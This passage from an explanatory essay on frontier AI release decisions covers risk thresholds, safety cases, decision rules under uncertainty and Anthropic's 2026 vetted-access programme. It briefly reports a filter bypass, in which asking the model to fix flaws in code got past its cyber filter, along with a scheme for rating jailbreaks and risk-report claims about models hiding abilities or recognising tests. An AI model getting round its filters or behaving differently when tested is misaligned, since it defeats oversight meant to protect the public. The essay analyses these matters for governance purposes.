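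The reply does not show that everyone secretly has a price. Someone might choose vetted access because they believe it is wrong to release a product that on average causes more deaths than it prevents, whatever the financial gain. An economist can calculate a minimum price from that choice, but the person did not reason from that price, so using it to predict what they will do next would be a mistake.

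A stronger reason to state the weights is that a developer that doesn't may decide similar cases inconsistently and do worse on every measure. Suppose it chooses general release in the invented decision, which gains $0.9 billion but results in 45 deaths. A year later, a more cautious team turns down a release that would have gained $2 billion and resulted in 40 deaths. If the developer had made the opposite choice both times, it would have gained $1.1 billion more and five fewer people would have died.

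## Setting limits on acceptable risk

Cost-benefit analysis can justify almost any danger if the expected gain is large enough. Many people think some risks are unacceptable however large the benefit, and regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants partly work this way. They first set a limit on risk, then compare the benefits of only the options within it.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

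A risk threshold is the highest probability and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. For example, US aviation rules allow at most one failure per billion flight-hours that would prevent a safe flight and landing. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.

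In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds because they limit the harm itself. Capability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on who can use the model and how well potential victims are protected. The same hacking skill is much more dangerous in an open-weight model than in one that only 50 vetted security teams can use. The same risk threshold can also apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds for such different skills may allow very different amounts of risk.

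Capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk thresholds because a developer can test what a model does, while estimating the resulting harm means guessing about attackers and victims with little data from past incidents. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1% yearly chance that its model enables a catastrophic attack, and 50 groups would each attempt one attack a year. The model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.02 percentage points. The developer would set the capability threshold at the test score that experts associate with that increase. If the number of groups doubled, the developer would have to lower the threshold, even though the model had not changed.

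Risk thresholds have a better basis for what they measure, but not necessarily for where they set the limit, which is hard to justify. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries. The accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Capability thresholds have also proved harder to apply than the argument suggests. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. The models did well enough on quick biology tests that the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic revised its threshold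 for automated AI research in both April and July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Developers still rely mainly on capability thresholds, often with vague commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared company frameworks and gave them overall scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who would decide. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

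### As low as reasonably practicable

A single limit gives a company no reason to reduce a risk that is already just below it. Many industries therefore use two limits and require risks between them to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This rule originated in a British workplace safety law of 1974.

British nuclear regulation divides risk into three regions. If a member of the public faces a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable and the operator must reduce it or stop. Below one in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

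Suppose a factory exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-50,000 chance of death a year, which falls in the middle region. Over 25 years, this would cause an expected half a death. If each life is valued at $13.2 million, a safety valve that removed the risk would be worth $6.6 million. A $10 million valve would therefore fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, the factory must buy the valve at any price up to $19.8 million. It wouldn't have to buy the valve at $25 million, but it would if the price later fell to $15 million.

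Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues say that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution, and stifles innovation. The factor of three in the example is invented, and a different factor could change the result.

ALARP is also difficult to apply to AI safeguards because a safeguard can harm other people. Suppose a filter would prevent $10 million of damage by attackers but cause $20 million of damage by blocking defenders. If the developer counts the defenders' losses as a cost, that cost is less than three times the benefit, so ALARP requires the filter even though it increases total harm by $10 million. The developer should instead subtract those losses from the reduction in risk, and apply the factor of three only to costs such as engineers' time and computing power.

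### Safety margins

The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the margin is needed because developers can misjudge both the size of a risk and how well their safeguards reduce it. If the limit is a 10% chance of some harm and the true probability could be twice the estimate, a developer should accept only estimates of 5% or less.

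Developers can add a margin to a capability threshold too. If a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 80% of the tasks in a hacking test, the developer might require safeguards at 60%, in case the testers failed to bring out its full ability or users later give it better tools.

It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and the next threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing models wasn't mature enough to support one. A wide margin also holds back some models whose true risk is within the limit.

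### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, the argument is usually that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) makes eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then gives an overall assessment and lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This structure makes it easier for critics to identify which step is wrong.

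Safety engineers have criticised how AI developers use the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most AI safety cases are written to justify a release once the model is finished. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. An aircraft's safety depends on decisions made throughout its design, not only on passing tests. Feakins and colleagues also found an example that cited test results as direct support for the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the results were enough.

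A safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. If AI developers adopt the name but not the methods, the success of safety cases in nuclear power is no reason to trust safety cases for AI.

This last point seems right. The comparison with aircraft is less exact, because engineers choose the shape of a propeller, while developers only partly understand how training produces a model's behaviour. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on test results. But developers also make choices during training that affect safety, such as which material to leave out, and the safety case should explain them. Anthropic's August report partly does this, since one of its claims concerns whether training could have produced hidden misalignment.

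### A limit on the invented decision

Suppose the developer in the invented release decision rules out any option with more than a 10% chance of a loss above $10 billion.

| Option | Chance of losing more than $10 billion | Within the limit? | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0% | Yes | 0 |
| Vetted access | 0% | Yes | +$2.5 billion, +25 lives |
| General release | 30% | No | +$3.4 billion, −20 lives |

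General release breaks the limit because it has a 30% chance of losing $12 billion. Vetted access is then the best option, since it does better than withholding the model in both money and lives. Cost-benefit analysis narrowly favoured general release when each life was valued at $13.2 million. The limit reverses that result without requiring the developer to put a price on a life.

The limit can also rule out the option with the better expected outcome. General release passes only if the chance that attackers adopt the model faster is 10% or less. If the chance were 11%, general release would be expected to save $4.1 billion and about 21 lives more than vetted access, but the limit would forbid it. Anyone who supports the limit has to believe that avoiding a very large loss is worth giving up that much on average.

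The sharp cut-off at $10 billion is harder to defend. If general release had a 30% chance of losing $9.9 billion instead of $12 billion, it would pass the limit and then beat vetted access in the cost-benefit comparison. The rule would allow even a certain loss of $9.9 billion. It also ignores the 300 deaths in the bad outcome, because it limits only financial losses.

A single limit on losses above $10 billion would miss a 30% chance of losing $9.9 billion, so regulators often set several limits that together form a curve. For example, a developer could allow at most a 10% chance of losing more than $10 billion and at most a 20% chance of losing more than $5 billion, with similar limits for deaths. The 30% chance of losing $9.9 billion would then exceed the second limit.

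Developers can still be tempted to adjust their estimates when a curve sets the limit. A developer that wants to release its model could lower its estimate of the loss from $12 billion to $9.9 billion, and outsiders would struggle to prove the change unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that developers ask different people to estimate each step of an attack.

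### Several limits at once

Most developers track several risks, so they need to decide what happens when a model fails only one limit. Suppose the limit for each kind of catastrophe is an increase of 1 percentage point in its yearly probability. A new model would raise the chance of a biological attack by 1.2 points but lower the chance of an equally severe attack on the power grid by 3 points, because it helps operators fix flaws. If failing any one limit blocks release, the developer must withhold a model that would make catastrophe less likely overall.

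One argument for the veto is that developers could otherwise excuse almost any danger by predicting a large enough benefit elsewhere. A veto also gives them a strong reason to fix the specific problem, perhaps with a stricter biology filter that still lets the model help grid operators. Both arguments justify making the developer look for a better option first, but if none exists, a strict veto leaves people in greater danger. Koessler and colleagues propose softer consequences, such as requiring the developer to notify its board or a regulator, who might then have the power to block the release. That would allow exceptions without letting the developer approve its own.

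The opposite problem is that every risk can be within its limit while the total is too high. If a developer accepts a 1% yearly chance of each of 20 independent catastrophes, the chance of at least one in a year is about 18%. If ten developers do the same, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is about 87%. A developer can also split one kind of risk into two categories and give each the original limit, which doubles the risk it allows.

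The obvious remedy is to limit the total risk. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with risks of 60, 10 and 10 in a million would have failed the old rules, even though its total of 80 is less than the 90 they allowed altogether. It passes the new rule, so a combined limit also avoids some unnecessary vetoes. But no AI company can enforce a total for the whole industry, so a regulator would have to divide the total among the companies.

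### The harm of withholding

The limits discussed so far apply only to harm from releasing a model, so withholding it always satisfies them. That approach is reasonable if the world stays much the same without the model, but attackers may be about to get similar tools from someone else.

Suppose an open model will match a developer's unreleased model in six months. If the developer withholds its model, defenders will be unprepared, and there is a 20% chance of attacks costing $15 billion. If it gives vetted users access, defenders can fix many flaws before the open model appears, and the chance falls to 5%. A limit that counts only the harm caused by the developer's release would allow both options, but a 10% limit on the chance of such a loss from any cause would rule out withholding.

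Some people would object that a developer is more responsible for attacks carried out with its own model than for attacks it failed to prevent, but they should still want to know that withholding the model carries a 20% chance of disaster. A total limit also needs a rule for cases where every option exceeds it, such as choosing the option with the lowest chance of a very large loss. The limit depends on predictions about competitors too, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then act recklessly because it expects the others to.

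### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's experience is a useful test of fixed limits because it was the first AI company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. It said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an escape clause allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors weren't taking equivalent precautions.

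On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system. It kept its existing safeguards but no longer specifies a fixed list of safeguards for each future level. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop governments from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Every three to six months, the company now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models, including whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals. In October it completed one, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

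Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits the old policy with making the company build much stronger defences against jailbreaks. But he believes the higher levels would have required either a pause of perhaps several years or security measures that nobody knew how to achieve in time. He argues that a pause by one company would do little good if others continued and the evidence of danger was still unclear. He also worries that fixed requirements distorted the company's priorities. Its security staff concentrated on a few measures to protect model weights, possibly at the expense of many smaller improvements to the company's overall security.

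Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have given governments a credible warning, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends a release will attract less attention. Other companies may also weaken their own promises. Williams and Freund first criticized the change but came to support it on balance, because they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a commitment it is unlikely to keep. They still object that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work.

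The August report gives both sides some support. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded the company's February verdict. A company interested only in its reputation might have kept this quiet. But the gap lasted 11 months, and readers of the February report had no way to discover it.

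Anthropic has also shown restraint that its policy didn't require. In April it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking skills, and said the decision didn't stem from the policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These decisions weaken the argument that only a fixed limit can make a company hold back. Outsiders can rely less on a voluntary pause than on a fixed limit, since the company can end the pause whenever it likes, though the old policy's escape clause gave Anthropic some of the same freedom.

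## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Cost-benefit analysis and a limit on the chance of a large loss both require someone to estimate probabilities. In the invented release decision, the developer put the probability that defenders adopt the model faster at 0.7, but it has little evidence for that number. Analysts call it deep uncertainty when people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. The developer can still compare each option's outcome in each case. The table uses only the money figures, in billions of dollars.

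| Option | Defenders adopt faster | Attackers adopt faster | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vetted access | +4 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| General release | +10 | −12 | −12 | 12 |

Under the maximin rule, the developer chooses the option with the best worst result. That is withholding, which never does worse than the baseline.

Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If defenders adopt faster, general release is best, so withholding has a regret of $10 billion and vetted access $6 billion. If attackers adopt faster, withholding is best, so vetted access has a regret of $1 billion and general release $12 billion. The developer therefore chooses vetted access, whose greatest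 regret is $6 billion. General release had the largest expected saving at a probability of 0.7, so three reasonable rules lead to three different choices.

### The best worst case

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald treated a decision as a game against Nature, which chooses the true state of the world. He admitted that Nature hardly wants to cause harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since its choice is unknown. He called the rule minimax because it minimises the largest loss. Maximin is the same rule applied to gains.

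His assumption is more realistic in security, where a real opponent looks for the defender's weakest point. But whether attackers or defenders adopt a model faster depends on budgets, skills and habits rather than on an opponent's choice.

Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice is the best choice for someone who holds the least favourable probabilities. In the invented decision, withholding has the largest expected saving only if the chance that defenders adopt faster is 20% or less. A developer who follows maximin therefore acts like one who thinks there is at least an 80% chance that attackers adopt faster.

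The main objection to maximin is that it ignores forgone benefits. If vetted access would save $4 trillion in the good case and lose one dollar in the bad case, the developer would still have to withhold the model. The statistician Leonard Savage thought the rule far too pessimistic when applied to gains and losses in this way. His central objection, according to *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015), was that a decision-maker might ignore even extensive information.

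Suppose a test can show whether attackers or defenders will adopt faster, and is right 99% of the time. The developer plans to release the model generally if the test shows that defenders will be faster, and to withhold it otherwise. If attackers are in fact faster, the developer will wrongly release the model one time in 100, for an average loss of $120 million. Withholding without a test loses nothing, so maximin requires the developer to ignore the test. It would also forbid paying one dollar for a perfect test, because the developer would be a dollar worse off if attackers were faster.

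A defender of maximin can reply that Wald recommended it only when the probabilities are unknown. The $4 trillion example is persuasive partly because readers assume that the good case has a fair chance. The reply is good if people know nothing about the probabilities, but a developer that has run even a small trial knows something about them. Maximin is easier to defend when the worst result is a disaster nobody can recover from, since later gains can't make up for it.

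The result can also depend on the baseline, meaning the damage attacks would do without the new model. Suppose this is $20 billion in the case where defenders adopt faster, perhaps because heavy attacks make them hurry, and $5 billion in the other case. The worst total damage is then $20 billion if the developer withholds the model, $17 billion under general release and $16 billion under vetted access. Maximin now favours vetted access, although each option changes the damage by the same amount as before.

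### Keeping regret small

Savage reworked the rule in a 1951 review of Wald's book (Giocoli 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). He measured each loss from the best result available in the same state of the world, a difference now called regret. This removes the problem with the baseline, because adding the same damage to every option leaves the differences between them unchanged. The 99% test also has value under this measure, because a developer who follows its results has an average regret of at most $120 million, compared with $6 billion for vetted access without a test.

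Savage believed that an individual always has some opinion about the probabilities and so doesn't need the rule. He defended the rule as a compromise for groups, under which "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible". Suppose one of the developer's executives is sure that defenders will be faster and another is sure that attackers will be. The first thinks the company would give up $6 billion by choosing vetted access, and the second thinks it would give up $1 billion. But the first thinks it would give up $10 billion by withholding, and the second thinks it would give up $12 billion by choosing general release.

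The standard objection is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the developer could also withhold the model and pay for emergency defences, which would save $10 billion if attackers are faster but waste $5 billion if defenders are. The greatest regret is then $10 billion for withholding alone, $11 billion for vetted access, $15 billion for emergency defences and $22 billion for general release, so the developer withholds the model without buying defences. If the finance department then rules out the defences, which the developer had already rejected, the developer switches to vetted access.

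Savage replied that this makes sense for a group, because some members may prefer the new option and the compromise has to account for them. With the new option available, the executive who expects attackers to be faster has a much stronger complaint about vetted access, which by that executive's estimate gives up $11 billion instead of $1 billion. The reply is less convincing for a single decision-maker. Whoever draws up the list of options can also influence the choice, as with the weighted scores discussed earlier.

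Neither rule has won general acceptance. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) gives an example in which Savage's complaint about pessimism applies to regret but not to the original rule. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a rational rule should have and notes that no commonly used rule has all of them. According to Giocoli, Savage himself was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" by 1961 and had come to rely on personal probabilities instead.

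A developer can often narrow the probability to a range, even if it can't defend a single number. Vetted access has the largest expected saving when the chance that defenders adopt faster is between 20% and about 65%, the break-even points given earlier. A developer who is confident only that the chance is between 30% and 60% can therefore choose vetted access without either rule. If the range were 50% to 80%, the developer would still need a way to choose between vetted access and general release.

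### Looking for options that rarely fail

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems where the probabilities are unknown. Lempert (2019) warns in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that relying on predictions can be dangerous in a fast-changing world. The method uses computers to test plans against many possible futures instead of forecasting the most likely one.

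RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. People first set out the decision, including their goals, their options and what they don't know. A computer then simulates how each option would perform in a wide range of futures, which can take thousands to millions of runs. Analysts use statistical tools to find what the bad results have in common. People can then look for new options that address those weaknesses, or weigh the ones they already have.

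Suppose the developer simulates 10,000 futures that differ in how fast users install patches, how soon attackers get hold of the model and when a rival releases a similar one. The developer counts an option as failing in a future if it does at least $5 billion worse than the best option in that future. General release fails in 3,500 futures, withholding in 2,400 and vetted access in 900. In 800 of those 900, users take more than three months to install patches and nobody notices stolen accounts for more than a month. The developer could therefore add monitoring that catches stolen accounts within a week, which might reduce the failures of vetted access to 200 futures.

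These counts are not probabilities, because they depend on which futures the analysts chose to simulate. If the analysts had included more futures with slow patching, vetted access would have failed more often. The simulation also can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to include. Lempert (2015) therefore recommends using computers to help people discuss a decision rather than dictate the conclusion.

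People also have to decide what counts as robust. *Managing deep uncertainty* gives two definitions. A plan is robust if uncertainty hardly affects its performance, or if it leaves little cause for regret however the future turns out. In the invented decision, withholding is perfectly robust by the first definition, since its effect is zero in both cases, while vetted access is the most robust by the second. Choosing a definition can therefore raise the same disagreement as choosing between maximin and minimax regret.

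A plan can also change as evidence comes in. The developer could start with vetted access, admit more users if most patches are in place within a month, and admit fewer if thieves take over accounts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends a similar approach for regulators, who should be able to act early, expand their response and adjust quickly to new conditions. It helps to write down in advance what evidence would trigger each change, because the developer could otherwise describe any decision as adapting to evidence.

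### The precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify delaying cost-effective protection. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a version of this. The strong form forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it to be safe.

The weak form rules out very little. A developer could accept it and still choose any of the three options, as long as it didn't refuse to pay for safeguards merely because nobody had proved that attackers would adopt the model faster.

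The strong form of the precautionary principle seems to require withholding the model. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the principle also forbids inaction, because doing nothing can cause serious harm. General release might help attackers shut down hospitals, but withholding might leave hospitals open to attacks that the model would have helped prevent. Nobody can show that either course is safe, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein argues that it seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

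Supporters can reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so whoever wants to act should bear the burden of proof. This makes the principle consistent, but it then depends on a view about responsibility as well as on the uncertainty. They can also limit the principle to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself accepts a principle of that kind. This narrower version gives clear advice when only one option risks a catastrophe, but not when they all do.

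### Waiting and testing

A developer that withholds a model today can still release it later, so its options also include waiting and testing. Calculating what a test is worth again requires a probability. If that probability is 0.7, a perfect test of which side will adopt faster raises the expected saving from $3.4 billion to $7.0 billion (0.7 × $10 billion), so the test is worth up to $3.6 billion. The earlier figure of $4.8 billion was higher because it also counted lives.

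A less accurate test is worth less. A test that is right 90% of the time is worth $2.55 billion, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth $0.3 billion. A test that is right 56% of the time or less is worth nothing, because no result would give the developer a reason to change its choice.

Testing also takes time. Giocoli tells how Garret Schuyler, a US Navy captain, complained in 1943 that statisticians demanded such long trials of naval shells that "you've lost the war before you get the test over". Wald responded with a sequential test. After each observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or keeps testing, so clear results end the test early. The method doesn't require a starting probability.

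Suppose defenders patch 80% of flaws before attackers exploit them if defenders are the faster side, but only 40% if attackers are. The developer gives the model to a small group, tracks flaws one at a time and keeps a score that starts at 1. Each flaw patched in time doubles the score, because that result is twice as likely if defenders are faster. Each flaw exploited first divides the score by three, because that result is three times as likely if attackers are faster (60% compared with 20%). The developer stops and concludes that defenders are faster if the score rises above 19, or that attackers are faster if it falls below 1/19. This rule gives the wrong conclusion no more than about 5% of the time. Five timely patches or three exploits in a row from the start would be enough to stop.

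This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent and that the trial resembles a full release. A small, carefully chosen group of defenders may patch faster than everyone else would. Attackers may also do worse in the trial because they can't use the model until the full release.

Delay has a cost even if the test is perfect. Suppose the effects in the invented decision are spread evenly over two years, and the developer loses whatever part falls within the delay. Waiting a year for a perfect test then leaves an expected saving of $3.5 billion, barely more than the $3.4 billion from general release now. The developer can recover part of that loss by giving vetted users access during the year, which saves a further $1.25 billion on average.

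Delaying a public release doesn't remove all the risk, either. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know much less about how they make those decisions. A full assessment of a delay would include the risks from the company's own use of the model.

### Steps that nobody can take back

Publishing a model's weights has a further disadvantage when the developer expects to learn more soon. Suppose the effects are again spread over two years, and that after one year the developer will know for certain which side is faster. If it has released the model to everyone on its own servers, it can withdraw the model if the news is bad. Being able to do so removes a 30% chance of losing $6 billion in the second year, which raises the expected saving over the two years from $3.4 billion to $5.2 billion. If it has published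 the weights, it can't recall them, and the expected saving stays at $3.4 billion.

Economists call the $1.8 billion difference an option value because it comes from keeping the ability to change course. Publishing the weights could still be right if its other benefits were worth more, for example to defenders who need to run the model on their own machines. If the developer expected to learn nothing, the option value would be zero, because the developer would never have a reason to withdraw the model.

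Waiting can also cause lasting losses, for example if thieves publish a hospital's records while the developer is still testing a model that would have stopped them. The developer therefore has to compare the lasting losses from releasing the model with those from waiting, and ask how soon it would learn something useful by waiting.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how risk management changes as uncertainty grows. When people can foresee only the next step, they may need to be able to recover if it proves to be a mistake, and they need a way to find out what to do after that. Recovery is easier after a gradual release from the developer's own servers than after publishing the weights, although withdrawing a model can't undo attacks that have already happened.

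### Testing the people who decide

The person who signs a release decision may not understand it. Barrett and colleagues worry that companies make these decisions under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write the supporting documents. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but one written with AI can seem coherent even if nobody understands the system.

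They propose that the decision-maker also complete a Personal Understanding Statement, arguing that he or she understands enough to make the decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show that he or she can reason about it, explain it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it.

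In one demanding sample test, an expert plants errors in an analysis and asks the decision-maker to find them. In another, the expert changes some of the facts, and the decision-maker must write down what they predict will follow before seeing the answer. For example, someone about to approve general release in the invented decision might have to predict that vetted access would become the better option if the probability fell to 0.6. The decision-maker also has to estimate what would be lost by declining or delaying the decision.

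Decision-makers don't have to understand everything, but they list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. If the decision does, they must learn more, give good reasons for trusting someone who understands it, or not decide.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. During the trial, the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. One gap listed for that decision was the cost of declining or delaying deployment. The decision depended on this cost, but the decision-maker did not understand it "at all".

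The trial shows that the method can expose gaps, but not that it leads to better decisions. The team devised the tests and has not yet taken them. Some would be hard to grade, since nobody can check an estimate of the harm from delay against a known answer. In a large company, the chief executive may rely on a head of technology, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not settle how a chief executive without technical expertise could show that such a chain of trust is justified.

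## Giving the strongest models to vetted defenders first

In the invented decision, vetted access was the best option under minimax regret and under a limit on large losses. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried vetted access with real models in 2026. Anthropic's case is better documented. The company changed its arrangements several times in eight months.

### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, after the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. This was the company's first such check. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. About 50 partners that build or maintain important software could use it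 through a programme called Project Glasswing, but only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this. In the system card, Anthropic assesses the model under that policy for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated AI research, and concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. Hacking was not among the risks covered, so a developer that followed only its written thresholds could have released the model to everyone. This is a weakness of thresholds, which cover only the dangers that someone thought to include.

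Anthropic cited the model's dual-use hacking skills but did not quantify the benefits or the risks. The decision also prevented everyone outside the programme from using the model for programming and research, where it was a large advance.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

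Security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Some outside evidence suggests otherwise. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks. Schneier also complains that almost nobody has patched the flaws and that Anthropic is asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

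Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would have helped attackers. So that outsiders could still check its findings later, it published a ledger of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, which reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. Once Anthropic publishes a finding, outsiders can use the hash to confirm that the company hasn't rewritten it, but not that the flaw was serious.

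### One model, two levels of access

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers, bringing the programme to about 200 members. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that many other companies will have similar models within six to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools.

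A week later, the company launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. People outside the programme therefore got most of the model's abilities, and missed mainly its help with hacking, biology and chemistry.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it described Fable 5's safeguards as robust enough. It had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and its tests may have finished between the two statements. But it had never published a standard that the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company had become more willing to accept the risk.

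The launch also created a privacy risk. Anthropic began keeping all conversations with the new models for 30 days, including those of business customers, so that it could detect attacks spread across many requests. Thieves could steal these records. The company promised to log every time an employee looks at them and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

### The export-control order

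On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' method of getting past Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said recalling products for such findings would halt almost all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

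The letter gave no details of the government's concern, so its case is hard to assess. A short pause could have been reasonable, because one way round a filter might have led to others, and officials needed time to check. That reason supports suspending Fable 5 much more than suspending Mythos 5. Glasswing partners were already using Mythos 5 without the filters, so a way round them gave those partners nothing new.

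By 15 June, cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban, Infosecurity Magazine reported. On 26 June, officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Poireault (2026) describes these organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because officials knew who would use it.

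The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

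The company also proposed a way to decide how seriously to take a jailbreak. Anthropic would score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to use?
- How easily can people find out about it?

The Amazon method would score close to zero on the first question, because every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. The proposal includes no rule for combining the scores. If developers added them, a well-known trick that gave attackers nothing new could still be rated severe. Multiplying them would avoid this, since a zero on the first question would make the result zero.

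Version 5.2, released in November, kept the two levels of access, and its general version blocks fewer requests.

### OpenAI's tiers

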